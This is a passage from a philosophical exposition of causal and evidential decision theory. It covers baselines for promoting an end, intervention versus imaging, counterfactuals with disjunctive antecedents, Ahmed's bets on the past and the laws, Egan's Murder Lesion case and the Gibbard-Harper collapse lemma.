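Bedke concludes that the baseline should be the agent's worst option for achieving the end. He also considers a baseline of zero, but then even the worst option would be a means if it left the end some chance. Compared with the worst option, pressing A and pressing B each raise the probability of Debbie's end by 1, and sporadic training raises the probability of Bertie's end by 0.199. Bedke admits that the results depend on which options we list. If Bertie could also break his own leg, skipping training might become a means to finishing the marathon.

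Elson's condition is that the end be more likely given the action than given *some* alternative the agent can perform. This counts the same actions as promoting an end, since an action beats some alternative exactly when it beats the worst one. Whether pressing A promotes Debbie's end therefore depends on whether she *can* press C, even if there is no chance that she will. If C were in a locked glass case, nothing she could do would affect her end, and pressing A wouldn't promote it.

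Elson wants C to count as an alternative even if Debbie is certain not to press it. This is a problem for conditioning, because the ratio formula leaves P(E|C) undefined in that case. Intervention avoids the problem, because P(E|do(C)) is 0 whatever she is inclined to do.

A problem with such a low baseline is that almost everything promotes something. Elson imagines having $10,000 and wanting $20,000 in ten years. His chance of getting it is 0.7 if he invests the money, 0.1 if he does nothing, 0.05 if he gives half to charity and 0.01 if he gives it all away. On his account, the goal gives him a reason to give half away. He accepts this, and argues that we overlook such reasons because better options usually make them pointless to mention. If he also badly wanted to donate something to his old college, the goal of doubling his money would be a good reason to donate half rather than all.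 The example shows that donating half is better than donating all, but we can say that without also saying that donating half promotes the goal.

Sharadin and Dellsén instead make the comparison explicit. They hold that an action promotes an end only relative to some alternative action. Pressing A promotes Debbie's end relative to pressing C, but not relative to pressing B. Likewise, training sporadically promotes Bertie's end relative to not training at all, but not relative to training regularly. When people say that an action promotes an end without naming an alternative, they leave it to be understood from context, and usually mean relative to not doing the action. Elson objects that this leaves no definite answer to whether Debbie promoted her end. The objection has some force as a point about the word "promote", but it matters less for choosing, since someone who knows how each pair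 of options compares needs no further baseline.

The intervention reading also needed an explicit contrast, but a contrast doesn't by itself make a comparison causal. Sharadin and Dellsén compare conditional probabilities, and conditioning ranked open surgery and the keyhole method in the wrong order even though the contrast between them was explicit.

If an end is impossible, no action can raise its probability, whatever the baseline. Sharadin and Dellsén describe someone who wants none of his desires to be satisfied. This desire can't be satisfied, but they think a pill that frustrated most of his other desires would promote it. They therefore measure how well the world is expected to fit a desire instead of how likely the desire is to be satisfied. Elson replies that he would have no reason to drive halfway across Canada to see a Pacific sunset if he had no chance of finding fuel for the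 rest of the trip.

### Can one intervene to do "anything but A"?

Someone who doesn't want to name a contrast could instead try to give "not A" a probability of its own. The do-operator can't do this, because the model must have a unique solution after the change, and a disjunction would leave it with more than one. *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) examines how imaging, which doesn't have this limit, might do it. The paper shows that imaging gives the same results as the do-operator for ordinary actions, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar and that equally similar worlds share the probability they receive in proportion to what they already had.

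If we apply the same rule to "not A", and let s stand for the relevant facts before the action, we get

P(E//not-A) = Σ P(E|not-A and s) × P(s)

This is the adjustment formula with a disjunction in place of a single action. In the button example, s is whether a person knows the labels, and the formula gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, as before. Imaging spreads probability over the ways of not doing A, and Pearl points out that this amounts to assuming a policy in which someone finds out s, rules out A, and chooses among the remaining options in the same proportions as before.

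The proportions in the button example come from Pearl's example of diners who, after a terrible meal, say they should have asked their taxi driver for either of the town's other two restaurants. Drivers take 80% of passengers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others, so conditioning on "second or third" gives each of those a probability of 50%. Suppose, though, that one driver in ten always goes to the third restaurant, while the rest go to the first eight times out of nine and otherwise to the second. If these drivers had to avoid the first restaurant, then under imaging 90% of passengers would go to the second. The overall frequencies alone don't determine which figure to use.

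Pearl presents a case for each side. A defender of imaging can say that it gives the best guess until we learn more about the drivers. A defender of causal models can say that, until we know how drivers behave when they have fewer choices, we can justify only a range, from the result for one restaurant to the result for the other. For Debbie, that range is 0 to 1. Pearl concludes that the extension requires assumptions we may not be willing to make.

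Others have extended causal models to such cases in different ways. In *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, Rosella and Sprenger (2023) take a weighted average over the modified models that make the disjunction true. In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther wants causal models to allow for disjunctive causes. Joseph Halpern and Pearl had set these aside because they held that none remain once all the relevant facts are known.

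### Two switches and a light

Whatever a planner should do with "not A", we can also ask how people understand it. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, studied this by asking people online to judge whether sentences were true. In their scenario, two switches control a light, which is on only when both switches are in the same position. At the moment both are up, so the light is on. Two of the sentences were:

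- If switch A was down or switch B was down, the light would be off.
- If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off.

In classical logic, the two if-clauses are equivalent by one of de Morgan's laws, because the switches are "not both up" exactly when at least one of them is down. But in *Breaking de Morgan's law in counterfactual antecedents*, Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang (2016) reported from a web survey that the first sentence can be true where the second is false. They explain that only the second depends on what would happen if both switches were down, in which case the light would be on.

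A simple similarity account predicts that both sentences are true. The closest worlds in which the switches aren't both up are those in which only one has moved, and there the light is off. A world with both switches down involves an unnecessary second change, so it shouldn't matter. A defender could count that world as equally close, which would explain the doubts about the second sentence, but then the first sentence should be doubtful too. Ciardelli and colleagues explain the difference by combining causal reasoning with a theory of "or" on which a disjunction raises separate alternatives. For the first sentence, people consider A being down with B left alone, then B being down with A left alone, and the light is off each time. "Not both up" doesn't divide the possibilities this way, so people also consider both switches being down.

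Researchers disagree about how much of the similarity account must be abandoned. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Fixing de Morgan's Laws in Counterfactuals*, say that the study appears to challenge both the claim that similarity plays a role in counterfactuals and the claim that logically equivalent clauses are interchangeable in them. A similarity theorist could keep the first claim and give up the second by ranking worlds separately for each alternative that an "or" introduces. Schwarz thinks that sentences true in the same circumstances can obviously contribute differently to longer ones, as with "I can prove that ...", but he finds the result about counterfactuals more interesting.

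Similarity accounts had trouble with "or" even before the switches study, and Romoli and colleagues note in *Alternatives in counterfactuals* that this had led several theorists to combine these accounts with alternatives. "If Debbie had pressed B or C, she would have got what she wanted" is true on a simple similarity account because, of the two, she would have pressed B. Yet the sentence seems to imply that C would have worked too. *Simplification of disjunctive antecedents* describes two approaches to this apparent inference, one of which treats it as logically valid on at least one reading.

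The experiment may also help explain why Debbie seems to promote her end. If people understand "if she hadn't pressed A" as they seem to understand "if the switches were not both up", they will think of C as well as B, even after hearing that she would have pressed B. Pressing A would then seem to make a difference, because pressing C would have left her with nothing.

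## A coin toss and a bet on the past: where intervention and similarity come apart

For an action as definite as pressing one particular button, intervention and non-backtracking imaging have given the same figures in every example so far. Huber's proof shows why. In his causal models, all the uncertainty lies in the exogenous variables, whose causes the model leaves out, and equations determine everything else from them. If the equations contain no loops, each setting of the exogenous variables leads to exactly one world. An intervention replaces the equation for the action with a fixed value. Each setting keeps its old probability but now leads to a world in which the agent does A and the consequences follow. The intervention therefore moves probability from one world to another, just as imaging does if we call the new world the nearest A-world.

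Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, also writes the result as an average. With u for a complete setting of the exogenous variables, it gives

P(E|do(A)) = Σ P(E|A and u) × P(u)

This is the adjustment formula with the exogenous variables in place of stone size. But in a deterministic model, u already determines whether the agent does A. For any u that leads her to do something else, "A and u" has probability zero, so the ratio formula divides by zero. Huber acknowledges this gap and notes that the missing value can always be found from the model's equations. That is a good answer if it makes sense for the agent to do something that u rules out.

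The two readings also differ slightly in their logic. On the interventionist reading, the step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" can fail when B is itself a counterfactual, though the step is valid on Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts. Stern (2016) discusses this result, due to Rachel Briggs, in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. In an example of Pearl's, two members of a firing squad fire if and only if the captain signals, and either shot kills the prisoner. Suppose the captain signals and both fire. Intervening to make the first man fire removes the captain's influence on him. So if he had fired, then if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would have died. He did fire, but if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would have lived. Gallow restores the inference by leaving the model unchanged when the agent actually does A. The claim that A makes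 E more likely is unaffected because it doesn't put one counterfactual inside another.

### Two buttons that start a random process

Suppose two buttons each start a genuinely random process. Left has a 0.7 chance of producing the end E, and Right has a 0.4 chance. Nothing confounds the choice of button, so conditioning and intervention both give these probabilities. Pressing Left therefore promotes E relative to pressing Right.

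Suppose we read "the probability of E if she pressed Left" as the probability of the counterfactual "if she pressed Left, E would happen". Some of the closest worlds in which she presses Left contain E and others don't, so the counterfactual is false on Lewis's truth conditions. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that if such counterfactuals are false in every world, they all have probability zero. Neither button then makes E more likely than the other does. In Gallow's example, someone charges you $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You are sure to lose either $99 or $100 if you take it. But "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have probability zero, so the expected utility U of taking the bet is zero, which makes it no worse than declining.

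Lewis also held that the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. This makes the counterfactual true when she presses Left and E happens, so its probability is P(Left and E) rather than zero. That is no improvement, because the probability now depends on how likely she is to press the button. If she is 10% likely to press Left and 90% likely to press Right, the two counterfactuals have probabilities of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so Right looks better simply because she is more likely to press it.

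### A fact about what would have happened

Stalnaker's theory avoids this result by accepting conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if A, E would happen" or "if A, E would not happen" is true. If every world has a single nearest world in which she presses Left, then E either happens there or doesn't. Someone who knows the chances can be 70% confident that it does, so the counterfactual for Left gets a probability of 0.7, and the one for the other button gets 0.4.

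Gallow points out that the formula for U depends on more than the principle. Either "E would happen" or "E would not happen" must also be true, an assumption Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy. This assumption can fail if nothing settles which Left-world is nearest. On an approach Stalnaker defended, a sentence is then true only if it is true on every acceptable way of choosing the nearest world. The sentence "either E would happen or E would not happen" meets this condition, but neither half does on its own.

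If nobody presses the button, it is hard to see what would make one half true rather than the other. We can't use similarity to choose between a Left-world with E and one without it if both match the actual world equally well until the process ends. The figure of 0.7 comes from the chances, not from similarity.

Huber's models satisfy conditional excluded middle because they put all the randomness in the exogenous variables. To fit the buttons into such a model, we would add a hidden variable that fixes in advance whether both buttons, only Left, only Right or neither would produce E. As with the two operations for a single kidney patient, the chances don't determine how probable each of these cases is. The probability that both would work could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4. The intervention reading doesn't require the hidden variable, because a causal model can instead contain a probability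 table with the entries 0.7 and 0.4. P(E|do(Left)) is then 0.7 even if there is no fact about what an unpressed button would have done.

### Expected chances

Lewis rejected counterfactual determinacy but thought that there was usually a fact about what the *chances* would have been. "If she pressed Left, E would happen" may be false, but "if she pressed Left, E would have a chance of 0.7" is true. We can therefore weight each possible chance x by the probability that it would be the chance of E:

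P(E, supposing A) = Σ x × P(A > the chance of E is x)

Suppose she is 80% sure that Left's mechanism is in good repair, in which case pressing Left would give E a chance of 0.8. If the mechanism is worn, the chance would be 0.3. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. This spells out the dependency hypotheses in Lewis's version of causal decision theory, each of which specifies what the chances would be for every option.

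The formula still contains a counterfactual, but it uses similarity only to keep the mechanism in its actual condition when we suppose that she presses Left. The chances then determine how probable E is. Brian Skyrms obtained the same figure without appealing to similarity. He distrusted ordinary counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, so he listed the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence and averaged the chance of E given the action and each possible combination of those factors. Gallow proves that the two methods agree if each set of hypotheses settles the chances, one set is a finer division of the other, and the agent has no special evidence about how the random process will turn out. In the button case, then, the similarity reading gives the right answer because it holds the same things fixed as the intervention reading.

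Similarity might matter more if even the chances were unsettled. James Joyce asks what the chance would be, if you had one more child than you will actually have, that she grew up to be a dentist. He thinks there is no answer. For such cases he requires only that the imaged probability of E be at least the expected chance of E and at most one minus the expected chance of not-E. According to Gallow, Brian Hedden doubts that we can have definite counterfactual chances where we lack definite counterfactual outcomes, and suggests using imaging there too. But worlds with different extra children may be equally similar to ours, in which case similarity doesn't determine a number either. Intervention has the same problem with "have another child" as with "don't press A", because each phrase covers many different things that could happen.

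A causal model and a similarity account can also give different answers after a coin has landed. Suppose you refuse a bet on heads, someone tosses the coin anyway, and it lands heads. Most people would say that you would have won if you had accepted. A causal model gives the same answer, because your bet has no effect on the coin and the model keeps the coin at heads. But if worlds can differ from the actual one from the moment you accept the bet, the coin lands tails in some of the closest ones, and "you would have won" is false. Sidney Morgenbesser raised this objection to similarity accounts, and Gallow regards the causal model's answer as an advantage. One can repair the similarity account by counting worlds as closer if they preserve whatever the bet doesn't influence, but that uses causation to define closeness. The difference affects regret more than choice, since before the toss the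 causal model and the expected-chance formula both give heads a probability of one half.

### A bet on one's own past

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* describes a case in which the world settles the agent's action in advance. Bob has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and Alice must take one of two bets that P is true.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
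| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Before Alice chooses, Bob tells her that P is true if the world's past causes her to take Bet 2, and false otherwise.

Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. But suppose Alice is certain of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. If she takes Bet 1, the past led her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* that causal decision theory recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and that this refutes the theory.

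Let the end E be that her bet wins. Both bets are on P, so E occurs exactly when P is true, and conditioning gives P(E|Bet 2) = 1 and P(E|Bet 1) = 0.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz discusses a similar version of the case. He objects that the proposition corresponding to P implies that the agent will act in a certain way, so it isn't clear that its truth is outside her causal control. We can meet this objection by making P a claim about the distant past alone. Let L be a full statement of the deterministic laws. P is then the claim that a thousand years ago the world was in one of the states that, given L, lead to Alice taking Bet 2. Nothing she does now affects the state of the world a thousand years ago.

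If we hold that state fixed and Alice thinks P is 50% likely, the probability that her bet wins is 0.5 whichever bet she takes. Neither bet promotes E relative to the other, so the better terms decide the matter:

U(Bet 1) = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.50

U(Bet 2) = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.50

V(Bet 1) = −1 and V(Bet 2) = 1

The calculation has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the extra thousand corresponds to the better terms here. But when Newcomb's predictor is 99% accurate, a few players take both boxes and find the million. Nobody who takes Bet 1 wins $10, and nobody could if L is true. The calculation of U(Bet 1) therefore assigns a probability of one half to an outcome that Alice is certain won't occur.

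### Small miracles or a different past

Suppose L is true and Alice takes Bet 2. In any possible world where she takes Bet 1, either the past is different or L is false. By Lewis's standards of similarity, the closest such world shares nearly all of the actual past, with a small miracle (an event that breaks the actual laws) just before the choice. The state of the world a thousand years ago is unchanged, so P is still true and she wins $10. This is why his reading gives both bets the same chance of winning.

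Cian Dorr holds the laws fixed instead. On his view, if Alice had taken Bet 1, the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning of the universe, so P would have been false and she would have lost. Imaging that holds the laws fixed gives P probability 1 if she takes Bet 2 and 0 if she takes Bet 1, as conditioning does, so a causal decision theorist who accepts Dorr's counterfactuals will take Bet 2. She could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because Dorr says the past would have differed only in tiny details, such as the exact arrangement of atoms, which need not change what a predictor noticed yesterday.

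The intervention reading gives the same answer as Lewis's account here. In a causal model, the past influences both Alice's choice and whether her bet wins. Setting the choice from outside cuts the arrow from the past to the choice and leaves the past unchanged, so the probability of winning is 0.5 for both bets. But cutting the arrow means supposing she takes Bet 1 even when the past and the laws lead her to take Bet 2, which would break a law she is certain of.

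von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, compare the usual treatment of altered circumstances in causal models to a "small miracle". They develop an alternative that keeps the equations and changes the exogenous variables instead. Causal models can therefore represent either choice, and they don't tell Alice which to make.

### Betting on the laws, and on history

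Lewis's miracles cause more obvious trouble when the agent is betting on the laws themselves. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, discuss another of Ahmed's cases. A scientist is almost certain that the deterministic laws L are true. She must conclude a paper by either endorsing or denying them, and she cares only about being right. Surely she should endorse them.

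Suppose that L is true and she endorses it. The closest world where she denies it has the same past but contains a small miracle, so L is false there and her denial would have been right. Now suppose that she denies L but would have been right to endorse it. Then L is true in the closest world where she endorses it. That world shares its past with the actual one, so if L were true in the actual world too, the same past would have led her to endorse it. She didn't, so L is actually false and her denial is right. Therefore, whenever endorsing L would succeed, denying it would too, and this reasoning makes denial at least as good a way to be right, however confident she is in L.

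Dorr's reading avoids this, because the laws stay the same whatever she does. But Williamson and Sandgren give a parallel case about the past. The scientist is certain of determinism and almost certain of H, the hypothesis that the universe was once in a particular state. Suppose she affirms H, and H is true. On Dorr's view, if she had denied H, the past would have been different and H would have been false, so her denial would also have been correct.

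The table below uses invented numbers. Alice thinks P is 50% likely. The scientist is 99% confident in L and 99% confident in H. She is equally likely to endorse or deny each, and doesn't regard her choice as evidence about either. We assume that if L or H is actually false, it would have been false whatever she did.

| Reading | Bet 1 wins / Bet 2 wins | Right to endorse L / to deny it | Right to endorse H / to deny it |
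|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0 / 1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Intervention | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Similarity with small miracles | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.495 / 0.505 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Similarity with fixed laws | 0 / 1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.495 / 0.505 |

For example, small miracles give 0.505 for denying L. The worlds where L is true and she endorses it have a total probability of 0.495, and they all move to worlds where L is false. Worlds where L is already false add the other 0.01.

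Intervention gives sensible advice about both L and H because it leaves unchanged whatever the choice doesn't influence. The model for L contains the choice and the laws, and the model for H contains the choice and the past. Neither model contains both the past and the laws, so neither shows that the hypothetical choice conflicts with their combination.

### Can we hold the past and the laws fixed together?

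Suppose Alice is now only 99% sure of L and still thinks P is 50% likely. L and P together entail that she takes Bet 2, so they can't both be true on the supposition that she takes Bet 1. Their probabilities on that supposition therefore can't add up to more than 1. Her present probabilities for them add up to 1.49, so at least one must be lower on that supposition than it is now. This applies to any kind of supposing that makes the supposed action certain and obeys the ordinary rules of probability.

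In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues more generally that no theory that evaluates an option by supposing that the agent takes it can give both of the answers causal decision theorists want. Those answers are to endorse a deterministic theory one is confident of and to take both boxes in a problem like Newcomb's.

Gallow accepts that if you had chosen differently, the laws would not have been broken. He also accepts that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. But he denies that we may draw conclusions from the two claims combined. On his theory, a causal model is correct only if its variables could take any combination of values. A model that includes your choice, the laws and the initial conditions fails this test, because the laws and the initial conditions entail your choice. Each counterfactual is true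 because a smaller model supports it, but no correct model supports both.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the facts outside your causal control can logically entail facts within it, as Schwarz observes in *Decision-making under determinism*. Thomas McKay and David Johnson give an example in which you could toss a coin but don't. You don't control whether the coin fails to land heads, because no choice of yours would ensure that it landed heads. The same goes for tails. But you do control whether it fails to land heads *and* fails to land tails, since tossing it would make it land one way or the other. You might likewise control whether the past and the laws are *both* as they are without controlling either of them.

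Gallow doesn't claim to know whether you do. He is unsure which choice would be best in a bet on the initial conditions and the laws together, and he thinks causal decision theory doesn't settle the question either. But his theory seems to give a definite answer about Alice. When P is stated as a claim about the distant past alone, her choice doesn't influence it, so causal decision theory still recommends Bet 1. Some causal decision theorists may not object to this. Schwarz, for instance, shares Ahmed's intuition about the bet on the laws but not about the bet on the past.

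Williamson and Sandgren would allow the closest world to be an impossible one, where the past and the laws are the same as in the actual world but the agent does what they rule out. Impossibilities make a world less similar to ours, so the closest such world contains only that one. The scientist should then endorse L, because L would be true whatever she wrote. They also offer a solution that uses only possible worlds. When she endorses L, she presumably means that L is true in *this* world. If she had denied it, a miracle would have made L false in the world where she did so, but her denial would still have been wrong about this one. Neither solution gives Alice a reason to prefer Bet 2, since P is equally likely whichever bet she takes, so Williamson and Sandgren treat bets on the impossible as a separate problem.

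One solution to that problem would be to evaluate each option using only the states that don't rule it out. If L is certain, the states in which P is true rule out Bet 1, so we would judge Bet 1 only by the states in which P is false. Bet 1 would then be certain to lose, and Bet 2 would be certain to win. This rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can make mistakes, because a full box then doesn't rule out taking both. The drawback is that the probabilities we use to evaluate an option now depend on which option it is, as they do in conditioning. Gallow lists Boris Kment, along with Sandgren and Williamson, among those who would modify causal decision theory in response to Ahmed's cases.

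Others doubt that the cases have much force. According to Gallow, Joyce suggests they are not genuine decisions, and Dorr suggests they are too outlandish for us to trust our judgements about them. Joyce's reply resembles the interventionist's claim that a player whose disposition settles what she takes isn't really choosing. But Alice compares the bets without knowing what she will do, and what she does depends on the comparison. A determinist can hardly ask more of any choice. Dorr's suggestion is more persuasive, though it is awkward for anyone who accepts causal decision theory mainly because of a judgement about Newcomb's problem, which is outlandish too.

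Ahmed instead thinks Alice should see her options as whole histories that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. The past differences are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but Bob's bet gives her a reason to care. This view is natural if she is certain of determinism, but it doesn't by itself show that she should take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who accepts Dorr's counterfactuals also thinks the past would have been different if Alice had chosen differently.

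## Murder Lesion: an act that reveals how well it would work

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whether the opaque box is full or empty, and Alice's Bet 1 has better terms whether P is true or false. A causal decision theorist can therefore choose without considering what her choice would reveal about the box or the past. Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) describes cases in which that evidence is harder to ignore, because the hidden fact that the choice reveals also determines which option is better.

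In Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred and thinks she probably won't. Hitting him would be very good for her and missing would be very bad, since he always finds out about failed attempts. She is confident in her aim, but she knows that a certain brain lesion leads people to attempt murder and also makes their hands shake as they pull the trigger. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss. Egan thinks it would be irrational for Mary to shoot.

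### Does shooting make success more likely?

James Joyce later made Alfred a dictator, which suggests a version with a single end. Let E be that the dictator loses power, let A be that Mary shoots him, and let the baseline be that she waits. If she shoots and hits him, he is certain to lose power. If she shoots and misses, he will be on his guard and never lose it. If she waits, he has a 0.5 probability of losing it. These probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.5 have the same relative spacing as Egan's payoffs, which were 10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for not shooting.

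Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are in Mary's position and that their shots hit 90% of the time without the lesion and 10% of the time with it.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Dictator loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 80 (8 hit) | 20 (18 hit) | 26 of 100 |
| Wait | 20 | 880 | 450 of 900 |

One person in ten has the lesion, but eight in ten of those who shoot have it. Conditioning therefore gives

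P(E|A) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

An intervention on shooting leaves the lesion as common as it was, so

P(E|do(A)) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

Non-backtracking imaging gives the same result. The 100 shooters keep their 26 hits, and the 900 who waited move to worlds in which they shoot with the brains they actually have, which adds 794 hits, for a total of 820 in 1,000. Waiting gives E a probability of 0.5 on every reading. Shooting therefore promotes E on the causal readings, but on the conditioning reading it makes E about half as likely as waiting does.

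In the kidney stone and smoking cases, evidential decision theorists tried to show that conditioning, used properly, gives the causal answer. They have less reason to try this in Murder Lesion, because conditioning already supports Egan's verdict that Mary should wait.

### Egan's proposal

According to Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Egan accepts that causal decision theory gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, and he wants Mary to use her beliefs about what shooting would cause. He objects that the theory has her use the causal beliefs she started with, when she can already tell how shooting would change them. He doesn't conclude from this that evidential decision theory is correct.

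He therefore replaces P(A > E), the probability that E would happen if she shot, with the probability of the same counterfactual *given that she shoots*:

P(A > E|A)

Mary now thinks it 82% likely that she would succeed if she shot. But she can foresee that shooting would lead her to conclude that she probably had the lesion, which would lower that probability to 26%. Waiting gives 50%, so Egan's quantity is higher for waiting.

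Fusco finds the argument for this proposal attractive. A standard norm, conditionalisation, requires someone who learns exactly A to adopt the probabilities she previously had given A. So P(A > E|A) is the probability Mary will give to A > E once she learns A, and we normally trust better-informed judgements more. The proposal also seems to be a middle position, since it keeps the counterfactuals of causal decision theory and takes account of what the act reveals.

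### The collapse lemma

Gibbard and Harper had proved, in the paper that set out their causal theory, a result that removes this middle position. In Fusco's presentation the proof has three lines:

P(A > E|A) = P((A > E) and A) / P(A)

= P(E and A) / P(A)

= P(E|A)

Apart from the ratio formula, the proof needs only the assumption that whenever A is true, A > E is true exactly when E is. This follows from modus ponens and conditional excluded middle. If A and A > E are both true, E is true by modus ponens. If A and E are both true, "if A, E would not happen" is false, again by modus ponens, so A > E is true by conditional excluded middle. Fusco points out that the assumption also follows from a weaker condition, that each world is closer to itself than any other world is to it.

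In Mary's case, the lemma means that the counterfactual is true of the 26 shooters who hit and false of the 74 who miss. Its probability given that she shoots is therefore 0.26, the same as P(E|A). Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, given that a player takes one box, the probability that she would find the million by doing so is 0.99. Under Egan's rule, she should take one box, a result he didn't want.

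The lemma also explains why conditioning and counterfactual supposition agree only if learning that A is done leaves the probability of A > E unchanged.

Lewis might seem to escape, since he rejected conditional excluded middle and used counterfactuals about chances instead. But Fusco extends the lemma to his version. Egan's proposal would now weight each possible chance x of E by the probability, given A, that it would be the chance if A were done:

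Σ x × P(A > the chance of E is x|A) = Σ x × P(the chance of E is x|A) = P(E|A)

The first step has the same form as before: when A is true, the chance there would be if A were done equals the actual chance. The second step assumes that the agent matches her probabilities to the chances. Given that Mary shoots, the chance of success is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2, which again averages to 0.26. This version assumes that there is a fact about what the chance would be, which Fusco finds more plausible than the original assumption.

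### Two replies for the causal decision theorist

Fusco considers two ways for causal decision theorists to answer Egan. One is to accept the lemma and say that his proposal does not describe a third quantity. On this view, Egan has restated the appeal to evidence that they already reject in Newcomb's problem, so they can reject it here too.

Fusco prefers to deny that people should learn counterfactuals about chances by conditioning. She compares these counterfactuals with sentences such as "it might rain". Anyone who accepts that sentence should give rain a probability above zero. But if accepting it worked by conditioning on a proposition, someone who had ruled out rain could accept it and still give rain a probability of zero, because conditioning can't raise a probability from zero. So accepting "it might rain" must change a person's beliefs in another way. If counterfactuals about chances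 are similar, Egan can't assume that P(A > E|A) is how confident Mary should be in A > E after shooting.

Fusco suggests replacing conditionalisation with a norm that ties the agent's beliefs after the act to her earlier beliefs about what the chances would be. If Mary is certain beforehand that shooting would give E a chance of 0.9, then after she shoots, her probability for E should be 0.9. If an agent is unsure of the chances, her probability after acting should be the average chance she expected beforehand. This seems wrong in Mary's case, because it would make her 82% confident of success after firing but before seeing the result, although she knows that only 26 of every 100 shooters in her position succeed. Fusco offers the norm only as a start, and it would need some restriction to avoid this result.

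### A correlation that comes from not knowing the chances

An act can also be evidence about chances that it doesn't affect. Fusco (2024) gives an example with two coins in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*. Either both have a 0.9 chance of landing heads or both have a 0.1 chance, and you think these are equally likely. If you flip the first coin and it lands heads, both coins are probably biased towards heads, and the probability that the second will land heads rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If you instead place the first coin heads up, you learn nothing about the bias, and the probability for the second stays at 0.5.

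Stern noticed that this is a problem for Meek and Glymour's proposal to condition on an intervention that makes the act happen. Schwarz illustrates it with a version of the smoking case. The agent is certain that intervening to smoke has no causal connection with a good outcome E, but she is unsure of their chances. Under hypothesis H1, the intervention and E each have a chance of 0.9, and under H2, each has a chance of 0.1. She thinks H1 and H2 are equally likely.

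On either hypothesis, the intervention and E are independent. But the intervention is likelier on H1, so if it happens, that is evidence for H1:

P(H1|intervention) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

P(E|intervention) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(E|no intervention) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If she chose by these figures, she would intervene for the sake of E even though she was certain that intervening does nothing to cause it. Here 0.82 is misleading, although it was the causal figure in Mary's case.

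Stern traces the problem to a result of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines about averaging probability distributions. Two events may be independent under each of two hypotheses and still be correlated for someone who is unsure which hypothesis is true. In a simple case like this one, the correlation disappears only if both hypotheses assign the same chance to at least one of the events. Since people rarely know exact chances, Stern thinks a decision theory should handle such cases.

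### Keeping the weights fixed

Lewis's formula handles it by averaging over dependency hypotheses K with the agent's present probabilities. The only difference from conditioning is in the weights:

P(E//A) = Σ P(K) × P(E|A and K)

P(E|A) = Σ P(K|A) × P(E|A and K)

If H1 and H2 each keep a weight of 0.5, the probability of E is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, with or without the intervention. This removes the spurious correlation, which came entirely from letting the intervention change the weights. Likewise, the formula gives 0.82 for Mary because the weights of the hypotheses "lesion" and "no lesion" stay at 0.1 and 0.9 instead of becoming 0.8 and 0.2.

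Stern uses causal models as the hypotheses. Joyce had objected that Lewis's own are too detailed for human minds to entertain. A causal model needs to include only the variables that matter to the decision and any common causes of them. Within each model, Stern conditions on an intervention and not on the ordinary act:

P(E, supposing A) = Σ P(K) × P(E|do(A) and K)

Schwarz calls this proposal "doubly causal" because it both fixes the weights and replaces the act with an intervention. He argues that fixing the weights is enough. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the causal answer already follows if the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty.

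An agent can do without interventions if her hypotheses settle every confounder, but not if a hypothesis leaves some confounder to chance. Suppose one of Mary's hypotheses is that she has the lesion and the other is that she doesn't. Shooting gives no further evidence about the lesion within either hypothesis, so conditioning on the ordinary act yields success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and she doesn't need the do-operator. Suppose instead that she uses a single causal model in which the lesion has a chance of 0.1 and makes shooting more likely. The model is then her only hypothesis, so its weight can't change, but conditioning on shooting within it gives a success rate of 0.26, and only an intervention gives 0.82.

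In Schwarz's example, E is equally likely whatever the agent does, so it is clearly right to ignore what the intervention would reveal. But Mary's act reveals how well it would work. The formula uses the old weights in both cases, and Egan objects that an agent shouldn't keep them when the hypotheses disagree about which option is better.

### Deliberating until the options tie

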